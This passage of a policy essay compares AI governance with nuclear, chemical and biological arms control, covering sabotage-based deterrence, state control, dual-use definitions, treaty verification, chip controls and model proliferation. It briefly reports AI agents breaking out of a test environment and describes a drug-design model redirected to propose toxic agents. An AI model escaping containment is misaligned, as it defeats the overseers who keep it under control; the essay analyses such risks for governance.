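2. Its rivals find out, through spying or because the data centres are too big to hide.
3. The rivals fear that the project will end in domination by its owner, or in a system that no one controls. Either would be a disaster for them.
4. They sabotage it, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and, if those fail, bombing data centres.
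5. The first state foresees all this and doesn't start.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this is already more or less the situation, because data centres are vulnerable and powerful states would try to stop a rival from taking over the world. To make it less likely to go wrong, they suggest that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, put large data centres far from cities, and let each other see enough to avoid false alarms. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, uses their argument against the American policy of openly racing, saying that it would provoke sabotage and leave the United States less secure.

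The name suggests more similarity to mutual assured destruction than there is:

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | The completion of a project |
| When a state carries it out | After the attack | Before the harm happens |
| What it destroys | The attacker's country | Computers, data and perhaps power stations |
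| What each side must keep | Weapons that survive a first strike | Data centres that the other side can damage |

Destroying a country is a far heavier penalty than destroying a project, which affects how certain the threat has to be. Suppose a government values success at *B*, would lose *C* if its rivals sabotaged the project, and thinks the chance of successful sabotage is *s*. It does better to hold back if

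*s* > *B* / (*B* + *C*).

If a government would gain as much from winning the AI race as it would lose from sabotage, a 50% chance of sabotage is enough to deter it. If it would gain ten times as much, which is plausible when it could dominate the world and risks only some data centres, the chance has to exceed 91%. In a nuclear war, if a government would lose a hundred times what it could gain, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough. Deterrence under MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) therefore requires sabotage to be close to certain, whereas mutual assured destruction required only a small chance of retaliation.

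Spying might not provide that certainty. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable when the warning system is working, but a dangerous AI project may look like an ordinary commercial one until late in its development. Rivals could strike a harmless data centre by mistake or miss the one that mattered. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a large project is hard to hide because it employs thousands of people and uses a huge amount of electricity, and that a state doesn't need proof before it begins quiet sabotage, as long as the damage can be reversed. This is a fair answer to the worry about missing a project, but it leaves open when a government should move from tampering with software to sending bombers.

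Sabotage may also only delay a project, since data centres can be rebuilt and a copy of the model may survive elsewhere. Defenders of the strategy reply that rivals can attack again, and that a state expecting repeated attacks might give up or negotiate. Whether this works depends on how fast AI advances. A six-month delay would matter a great deal if a treaty were nearly ready, but much less if the project moved to a site inside a mountain.

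I think moving data centres into mountains is the most serious problem, because every government has good reasons to protect them from foreign attack, and every improvement in protection weakens the deterrent. Cold War stability improved when each side hid some of its missiles in submarines, whereas MAIM requires both sides to leave their most valuable computers exposed. Another proposal in Hatz's review, by Baum and colleagues in 2022, is that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If that threat worked, it would deter the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

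The closer nuclear precedent for MAIM may be the preventive strike. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The states that would have to threaten each other's data centres today are nuclear powers, so bombing a data centre could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

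Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's advice to make escalation clear and put data centres in remote places is meant to reduce that risk, and would probably help. Kluth doubts that any such contest would be stable. He compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver tries to frighten the other by accepting a greater risk of a crash. Anyone who thinks the world survived the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by luck could see MAIM as a plan to rely on luck again, with less warning and weaker penalties. Its defenders can fairly answer that the alternative may be a race with no deterrent.

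### Learning from a bad match

Critics often say that these differences are a reason to drop the nuclear comparison. Hatz replies that much of its value doesn't depend on the technologies being alike, and her review finds three such uses. The nuclear field provides concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, that help people describe both what is different about AI and what is similar. It also provides warnings about approaches that failed. Finally, it makes bold ideas easier to take seriously, since governments once discussed handing nuclear weapons to an international authority.

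She is right that a poor match can teach something. MAIM needs vulnerable machines, while mutual assured destruction needs weapons that survive, and this difference would have been harder to see without the older theory to compare against. But the first and third uses are far from showing that a policy would work. People once considered international ownership of uranium, so it is reasonable to consider something similar for AI, but they failed to achieve it for uranium.

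The warnings depend on similarity between nuclear weapons and AI more than Hatz suggests. The Baruch Plan failed because a rival feared permanent inferiority, so it is a warning for AI only if that fear is also present in the AI race, which it probably is. A second warning in her review comes from Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project's security. Soviet spies got through it, and Ord concludes that AI companies shouldn't assume secrecy will give them a comfortable lead and put off safety research until just before they reach powerful AI. His conclusion holds only if ideas about AI leak at least as easily as ideas about bombs did. This also seems likely, but it is a claim about AI that someone has to check. Hatz says that these uses benefit from "some minimal commonality".

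Each event in nuclear history happened only once, which makes its causes hard to establish. Researchers can't test whether a more tactful negotiator would have saved the 1946 Baruch Plan, so they can't be sure which of the causes of its failure mattered most. Many of the recommendations in the literature are still sensible, but the nuclear precedent supports them less than the citations suggest.

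### Custody, command and who should control AI

The nuclear comparison also raises the question of why a private company should have advanced AI, though the companies that use the comparison may not have intended this.

In War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, but she thinks the two cases differ in their safeguards. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors. A nuclear state also guards its warheads with soldiers and hopes never to use them, while an AI company makes money by getting its product to as many people as possible. Gibbons argues that if AI models really are an existential threat, they should get the same level of "surety" as warheads, which is American nuclear planners' term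 for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. But she doubts that this is possible now that the models have spread so widely, and she cites the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 as an example of the difficulty.

According to Gibbons, Anthropic lost its contract with the US defence department because it would not give way over uses connected with lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts found unlawful. The dispute gave rise to an argument for state control of AI. According to this argument, no government would let a private company own nuclear weapons and set conditions on how the armed forces could use them, so if AI is becoming as powerful as those weapons, the government shouldn't accept such conditions for AI either.

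Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, replied that AI resembles industrialisation more than it does a bomb. A bomb has one use, and a state can own every bomb without interfering much in people's lives. Industry produced tractors and trains as well as tanks, so a government that owned all of it would have owned most of the economy. Democracies instead bought weapons from private manufacturers, banned particular dangerous products, and left the rest of industry mostly in private hands. Horowitz and Kahn support the factual part of this reply, calling AI a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.

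Chakravorti (2026), in *Foreign Policy*, thinks people use the industrial comparison reflexively and should consider AI alongside nuclear weapons, because of the systemic risks, the need for coordination and the weakness of existing institutions. These are reasons to treat AI as dangerous and to build better institutions, but they don't necessarily justify state ownership. Patel's reply is persuasive about AI as a whole but weaker for a single system that could disable a country's defences or design a new pathogen, since industrial democracies did take direct control of some things, including explosives factories in wartime and nearly all the early work on fissile material.

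"State control" can also mean that a government owns the models, inspects them, forbids their release, or orders a company to provide them for any lawful purpose. Amodei's call for the government to stop the release of risky models would give it a veto. The defence department wanted freedom to use a model in ways its maker opposed. Someone can consistently support the first and oppose the second, just as they can want a regulator to ground unsafe aircraft without wanting the air force to be able to commandeer airlines. The nuclear comparison obscures this distinction because the same government both restrains and uses warheads.

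The nuclear comparison also tends to rest on the assumption that the technology is safer under state control. Gibbons gives reasons to think so, and elections do offer some protection. But the dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, where the danger comes from the government itself. The safeguards she lists for a president apply after the government has the technology, and she acknowledges legitimate questions about how well they work.

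American officials keep invoking the Manhattan Project, which the state controlled from start to finish. An executive order of November 2025 called the national effort on AI comparable to it in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams. The project began partly because of a letter that Leo Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that discoveries about uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs. The physicists feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, and towards the end of his life Einstein regretted signing the letter, as Gibbons recalls. By the time the Allies had good evidence about the German programme, in late 1944, the American one was far advanced, and the government did not stop it.

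## Dual use and the separation of peaceful from hostile uses

The physics behind the Manhattan Project led to both power stations and bombs, and governments have tried ever since to permit the power stations while preventing the bombs. Diplomats call a technology with both peaceful and hostile uses "dual use". People often call AI dual use too, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### Three meanings of "dual use"

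In export law and arms control, "dual use" usually refers to civil and military use. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences applies the term to technologies that can have both. A jet engine is dual use in this sense, and the important distinction is whether an airline or an air force is buying it.

Scientists more often use "dual use" to describe work that has both beneficial and harmful uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines dual-use science as research that people can apply to good ends, such as medicine, but could also misuse, for instance to develop biological or chemical weapons. This distinction is different from the one between civil and military uses, since an army can develop a vaccine and a cult can make nerve gas. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that this meaning is so broad that it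 covers kitchen knives, and suggest limiting it to technologies that could demonstrably do harm on a large scale.

Dual use can also mean that one component goes into many products. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The chips that train chatbots can also run weather forecasts or military software. In these cases, the main concern is how many other uses a government would disrupt by controlling the component.

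All three meanings of "dual use" appear in arguments about AI. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, means beneficial and harmful when he calls AI "inherently dual-use", like nuclear technology, because a model that helps design drugs might also help create a pathogen. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why governments fail to cooperate over AI, means civil and military when it calls AI's uses inseparable. Horowitz, Kahn and Patel, who oppose treating AI like a bomb, rely mostly on the component meaning, since they argue that AI goes into almost everything.

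President Biden's executive order added to the confusion by using "dual-use" to mean something close to "dangerous". The order called certain powerful systems "dual-use foundation models", and the description of them that *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) takes from the order lists only serious risks, such as help with CBRN weapons.

All three descriptions of AI can be true at once, but each needs its own evidence. For example, hospitals and armies might use the same model even if it couldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe. Inspectors might also be able to tell a hospital's work from an army's even if the model could help design a poison.

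### How the treaties draw the line

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries that have given up nuclear weapons run reactors and enrich uranium, as long as inspectors can account for the material. This works because every nuclear bomb needs a substantial amount of one of a few rare materials. Inspectors treat 25 kg of uranium-235 as a significant amount (Kamel, 2024, *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*). The arrangement is part of what diplomats call the "grand bargain", in which these countries also get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

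The Chemical Weapons Convention can't work this way because many of the chemicals have ordinary uses. Fritz Haber won a Nobel Prize for synthesising ammonia, which is still essential for fertiliser, and was a driving force behind the use of chlorine and phosgene as weapons in the First World War. The convention therefore bans chemicals according to their purpose, so a waterworks can legally use chlorine that would be banned in a bomb. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

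The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that guide inspections, but its ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. When Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Novichoks were not on the lists but were already illegal as weapons. Governments added them to the lists the following year.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit industrial plants as well as military sites. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe the OPCW's strongest power, the "challenge inspection". Any member can request an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused country can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the organisation's 41-member council can stop the inspection. However, no member requested one in the first 25 years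 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Routine work has been more successful, and by 2022 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of more than 99% of declared stockpiles, according to Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*.

The Biological Weapons Convention also prohibits materials according to their purpose. Members may not keep germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". But the convention has no schedules or inspectors. Since 1987 members have been expected to report every year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues counted three full-time staff in the unit that supports the convention.

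Governments tried to add inspections. Experts began studying possible methods in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States objected that inspectors might learn companies' trade secrets, and that a cheating country could still hide its work in places it had no duty to declare. Both objections can be right, because so much legitimate biology goes on in so many places that inspectors could see a great deal of it and still miss a weapons programme.

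### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1973 to 1991 it ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, behind a front of civilian pharmaceutical work. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people. The programme produced and stockpiled large quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

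One hint came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site. The scale of the programme became clear only after two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

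Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential and that Biopreparat went undetected under the convention because there was none. This is probably right, but inspectors don't always find secret programmes. Iran had accepted nuclear inspections, yet an Iranian opposition group exposed its undeclared nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA could then send people to check the group's claims, and it found that Iran had broken its obligations. Nobody could do the same after Sverdlovsk. An inspectorate may therefore be as useful for following up tips as for discovering violations itself.

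Like the IAEA, the OPCW can't force a government to comply. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

### A model that designs medicines

The best-known example of dual use in AI comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs. In 2021 the organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on science and arms control, invited the company to discuss how somebody could misuse its technology. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues had a model that proposed molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. As an experiment, they rewarded predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of molecules, including the nerve agent VX and many new ones that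 it predicted would be more toxic. The team published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational details.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect a tool for designing medicines, but not that the new molecules were as poisonous as the model predicted. Margaret Kosal, quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, adds that previously unstudied chemicals are harder to make and handle safely. Brackmann and colleagues note that an attacker would find a traditional agent easier to use because chemists already know how to make it.

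Each treaty suggests a different way for a government to let companies use models like this one for medicine while stopping anyone from using them for weapons.

The amount of computing used to train an AI model is the closest equivalent to a quantity of plutonium. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose an international system to block training runs above a fixed limit, and mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible starting point. Kamel objects that any such limit would have to keep changing, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this, and would have experts revise the limit whenever models reached a given performance with less computing.

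That may work for the largest general models, but it would miss small specialised ones. Suppose a company trains a drug-design model for a month on a single graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training would use about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, and the proposed limit is nearly 40,000 times higher. Even the threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order, 10²³ operations, is almost 400 times higher. If the government lowered the limit enough to catch this model, it would also catch a huge number of harmless ones.

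A government could require molecule-design software to reject the chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and their close relatives. This would be easy to implement and would stop the model from proposing VX, but it would do much less about new molecules, which are the reason for using such a model. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* examines another option, keeping hazardous information out of the training data. This could make the model worse at designing medicines, because it needs some data on toxicity to design ones that aren't toxic.

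An inspector at a chemical plant can take samples and look for equipment that the declared product doesn't need. At a drug-design company, the inspector would find the same computers and software whatever the company was doing. Urbina told Scientific American that the misuse experiment "wasn't any different from something we had done before". To detect it, the inspector would have to read the records of what the company had used the model to search for. Those records would also show which diseases the company was working on and which molecules looked promising, which are among a drug company's most closely guarded secrets. They wouldn't show misuse by somebody who had copied the software and run it at home.

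Judging by intent fits the example best. Urbina's team wanted to warn people, and the Chemical Weapons Convention permits protective work. A military laboratory that ran the same search to find a new weapon would arguably break the convention's ban on developing chemical weapons before it had made anything. If anyone made one of the new molecules to poison people, it would be a chemical weapon whether or not the convention listed it.

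Hostile purpose is harder to prove from computer files than from stocks of chemical or biological agents. Under both conventions, quantity is evidence of purpose. A few grams of a nerve agent may be for testing gas masks, but ten tonnes is far more than testing requires. File size gives no such evidence, since a list of 40,000 molecules takes up no more space than an ordinary day's work. In practice, a hostile purpose would often become visible only when somebody tried to buy ingredients or make the chemical, and at that point the existing controls on chemicals apply. In this example, those controls probably still do more than any rule about the model could.

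Grinbaum and Adomaitis prefer to judge research before anyone does it. They adapt a procedure from biology called "dual use research of concern", which is used to assess whether a project could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge that somebody could turn directly against public health or security. Some of their translations of its seven categories to language models are strained. For example, they turn a category about research that makes vaccines ineffective into a worry that chatbots are outpacing watermarks and fact-checking software, which is a real but very different problem. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* criticises the American version of the procedure for drawing hard boundaries around certain pathogens and kinds of knowledge, and for paying too little attention to science as a social process.

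Still, asking in advance has the clear advantage of prompting researchers to consider how others might misuse their work. Brackmann and colleagues, who work on the Spiez conferences, found that bad intentions were often less of a problem than researchers never having considered this. The drug-design experiment began when its researchers were invited to think about misuse.

### Did nuclear technology ever have a clear line?

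*The Tragedy of Productivity* contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where civilian reactors use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The paper argues that military and civilian AI systems are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", so it is "structurally impossible" to restrict one and permit the other.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich rejects the nuclear half of this contrast in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where the line between peaceful and hostile uses lay, and that governments settled this by negotiation because the technology itself did not determine it.

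The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. Enriching uranium to 4.5%, a normal level for reactor fuel, takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. In 1957 the CIA reported that a country with a sizeable civilian nuclear programme would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons programme.

Even nuclear explosions were once thought to have peaceful uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and releasing natural gas. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called this a peaceful explosion too. Hardly any government would accept that description today, although the physics has not changed.

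The distinction between peaceful and hostile uses can also become clearer over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so each side could tell them apart from above. The two governments then agreed to limit the missiles without inspections on the ground.

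The claim about AI is also too strong. Chlorine, too, is the same thing in different contexts, yet states banned its use as a weapon and kept using it to treat water. They can ban a hostile use of AI and keep the peaceful ones when the hostile use is specific enough, as they are trying to do for autonomous weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* is more convincing about research and general models, because a government that promised not to do military AI research could do nearly all of it and call it civilian.

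Critics of the nuclear comparison have a better argument than the lack of a clear line between peaceful and hostile uses, and it concerns how much inspections reveal about unrelated activities. Daley borrows two measures from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe: how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not deeply integrated, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns a lot about enrichment and very little about the rest of the country's economy or armed forces. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not mention any other kind of secret.

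Peaceful and military uses of AI are hard to tell apart and hard to inspect separately. According to Daley, one computing cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who checks one of these uses may learn about the others. Governments could run their military AI in separate data centres, much as they put missiles in silos, but a rival would learn little from this if the models in both places were the same.

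Restrictions also limit peaceful uses for the same reason. A country that gives up enrichment has to buy reactor fuel from someone else, and one that gives up the best general models may lose ground in medicine, software and finance at once. How much it loses depends on the restriction. A chatbot's refusal to help design nerve agents inconveniences a few toxicologists, whereas a limit on the power of all models affects everyone who would have used the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that rules should follow the risk of a particular activity and not a scientific field or its terminology, which favours narrow restrictions where they are enough. Anyone who thinks the danger comes from general capability itself will reply that narrow restrictions are not enough.

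### Is AI closer to chemistry or biology?

Chemical and biological arms control are more natural models for AI than a state monopoly on nuclear weapons, because private companies do most of the work in chemistry, biology and AI. These fields differ in how much inspectors can see.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private industry | Companies make the relevant chemicals in plants that they can declare | Drug companies, universities and hospitals all use the relevant equipment | A few companies train the largest models, and a vast number of firms and people use and adapt them |
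| Knowledge | Partly published, but a military stockpile needs ingredients in bulk | Genetic sequences travel as data, and a skilled laboratory can turn some into organisms | A finished model is itself a file |
| Concealment | Hard for a large stockpile, easier for a few kilograms | Easy, because cultures start small and a vaccine plant can serve as cover | Hard for the largest training runs, easy for small models and copies |

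Training the largest models looks more like chemistry, since it needs big data centres that are hard to hide. Companies could declare these sites, and inspectors could visit under rules that protected commercial secrets, as they do in chemical plants. The chemical industry accepted such inspections after pressing for limits on what inspectors could see. AI companies might accept them too, particularly if the alternative was differing national rules or no access to foreign markets. Daley considers this kind of computing harder to monitor than missile silos but easier than biotechnology.

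Once an AI model exists, biology is the better comparison. Brackmann and colleagues report that in 2020, researchers in Switzerland had a working copy of the COVID-19 virus 33 days after its genetic sequence appeared in a public database. The researchers had good reasons and needed an advanced laboratory, but a border inspector could have done little to stop them because the sequence crossed the border as information. Someone who obtains a copy of an AI model needs even less, because they can run the file on a computer without growing or synthesising anything.

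On balance, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for an AI agreement than the Biological Weapons Convention. Its ban on hostile purposes covers future inventions, its lists of chemicals give inspectors a starting point, and its inspectors can investigate accusations. An AI agreement that copied only the ban would lack inspections, the weakness that Biopreparat exploited. But most armies could give up chemical weapons without losing much, and few would say the same of AI. Inspections of large data centres would also miss small models like the one Urbina's team used.

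Encryption may be the most useful precedent for AI models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that AI and encryption both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. It suggests that governments might end up controlling them in similar ways. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. By 2000 it had dropped most of those restrictions, because the software was already available abroad and businesses needed it. Governments now mostly punish crimes committed with encryption rather than restrict the software. This is tolerable for encryption because a secret message does no direct physical harm. If governments come to treat AI models the same way, they will depend even more on controlling the chemicals, pathogens and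 equipment that an attacker would still have to obtain.

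## Proliferation of weapons and proliferation of AI models

Diplomats use "proliferation" to mean the spread of a weapon or of the means to make one. Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine states, while encryption spread because anyone with the software could copy it. How far governments can control AI depends a good deal on whether it resembles nuclear weapons or encryption.

### What has to spread

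To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs fissile material, plants to produce it, and people who can turn it into a bomb. A second bomb requires the same amount of material again. Training an AI model and using it take very different resources. A company needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, an enormous amount of data and skilled researchers to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it.

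A large model might have a trillion weights. If each takes up 4 bits, the file size is

10¹² × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes,

or 500 gigabytes. This fits on a portable drive and takes a little over an hour to download at one gigabit per second. Running it would take at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which a small company could rent. Smaller models need much less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that a single top-end gaming card could run models about as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier.

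Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, so the theft doesn't create a shortfall in the inventory, as stealing plutonium does. The only evidence may be a trace in a network log.

### Chips as the uranium of AI

Nobody can count the copies of a model file, so people who want to slow the spread of AI mostly focus on chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares chips with uranium. Both are physical, hard to produce and available from few suppliers. Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear comparison, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design.

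Chips are harder to detect than fissile material. Fissile material is radioactive, and inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium by wiping surfaces with a cloth, sometimes long after the uranium is gone. A crate of restricted chips looks like any other crate of electronics. Satellites can spot a huge data centre, but a thousand chips in an ordinary building are much easier to hide.

The amount of computing that somebody needs also falls as algorithms improve, whereas a nuclear bomb still takes kilograms of fissile material. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If a model takes *C* operations to train today, an equally good one would take

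*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

operations after *t* months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four years, or one sixty-fourth as much. The rate may not last, but if it roughly holds, a limit on large computing clusters delays any particular capability by a few years.

Released weights have no nuclear counterpart. The nearest thing is a bomb design, but somebody who downloads a bomb design still has to find the uranium, while somebody who downloads a model has the finished product. (The finished product is not itself a weapon, of course, which limits the comparison in the other direction.)

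Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can delay competitors but cannot permanently stop them from catching up. Controls also give the countries that are cut off a reason to develop substitutes. If open-weight models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, those countries have less need to stockpile restricted chips. All this seems right, and it means the uranium comparison supports a narrower use of chip controls, which is to slow down the few organisations that try to train the most powerful models.

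### The plan in "Superintelligence Strategy"

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine their deterrence theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, with a plan for non-proliferation. Threats of sabotage may restrain governments, but terrorists and other "rogue actors" are less predictable, so the plan tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from them. It has three parts:

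- compute security, which means knowing where advanced chips are and preventing smuggling
- information security, which protects model weights and sensitive research
- AI security, which makes models hard to misuse and keeps them under control

One proposal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and buyers would report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips stayed there. Owners would have to prove that they had disposed of broken or obsolete chips, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

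Unlike uranium, chips can be designed to help enforce the rules. A chip could estimate its location by exchanging signals with several known locations. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 200 km away. That is precise enough to identify the country in most cases. A chip that had crossed a forbidden border could shut itself down. Chips could also stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their permission, or block connections to unapproved chips, which would make it harder to build a large cluster out of smuggled ones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect such locks to reduce smuggling but not end it.

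They argue that export controls have helped make catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare. This is plausible, but so are other explanations, such as the difficulty of the work and the small number of groups that want to do it. They also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used for a model and its performance on standard tests. That is a good reason to control chips to stop somebody from training a powerful model. But terrorists couldn't train one, and they don't need to if they can get the weights of somebody else's. The plan's chip controls therefore matter more for states and large companies, while its defense against terrorists depends mainly on its second and third parts.

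Hatz also reports the criticism that such schemes rely on a "club" of technologically advanced states and could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. One proposal in her review, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", is meant to address this criticism by copying the nuclear bargain. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict non-members' access to chips.

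### Sixty-one years and four months

The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel is thought to have had them since the late 1960s, though it has never said so. India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998 and North Korea tested one in 2006. Eight more states therefore acquired nuclear weapons over 61 years, or one every seven or eight years, and none has done so since.

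AI models have spread faster than nuclear weapons did. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. Only one more country gained the bomb at that point, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model from the day it is released.

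The price of a given AI capability also falls quickly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the cheapest models that reached the test score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The price of processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a factor of more than 280. Prices for more difficult tasks may not fall at the same rate.

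The number of holders of a weapon is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because eight more states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1945 and none of them has used one in war. The lag between closed and open models also doesn't measure how dangerous either kind is. If the best closed model can't give serious help with a pathogen, an open model that matches it four months later can't either. If it can, Epoch's estimate suggests that the help will soon be widely available, provided open models keep pace in biology as well as on general tests.

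Cheaper AI doesn't make an attack proportionally cheaper. For example, if a project needed $10,000 worth of AI and $1 million worth of everything else, making the AI a hundred times cheaper would reduce the total cost by about 1%. A model that could replace expensive specialists would save much more, but whether it can do that depends on the uplift it provides, which can't be inferred from its price.

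### How AI spreads, and what can stop it

No single control covers all the ways in which a group or a country can get an AI capability that somebody else developed first.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Controls that affect it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The weights | Laws and company policies that apply before release | Every copy made afterwards |
| Theft | The weights | Computer security, checks on staff | Copies that have already left |
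| Copying from a model's outputs | A new model that imitates the first | Identity checks, limits on heavy use | Collection spread over many ordinary-looking accounts |
| Smuggled or rented chips | The means to train and run models | Export licences, inspections, locks on chips | Chips already in the wrong hands |
| Independent development | A home-grown model | Chip controls, for a time | Better algorithms and domestic chips |

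Sharing a model's weights with a limited group can lead to their unauthorized release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Stealing weights from a company that doesn't share them is harder, but perhaps not hard enough to prevent theft. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that a spy could follow most companies' AI projects with nothing more than an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. Following a project is easier than copying its weights, but it could help a spy copy them.

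Copying from outputs, or "distillation", doesn't require access to the weights, and export controls on chips don't prevent it. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford did this with 52,000 examples for less than $600. The answers of their model, Alpaca, closely resembled those of the OpenAI model it had learned from. A later study from the University of California, Berkeley found that such imitations picked up the style of the original much better than its knowledge, so distillation captures less than stealing the weights would. It can still save a capable developer a lot of work. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek using its models in this way.

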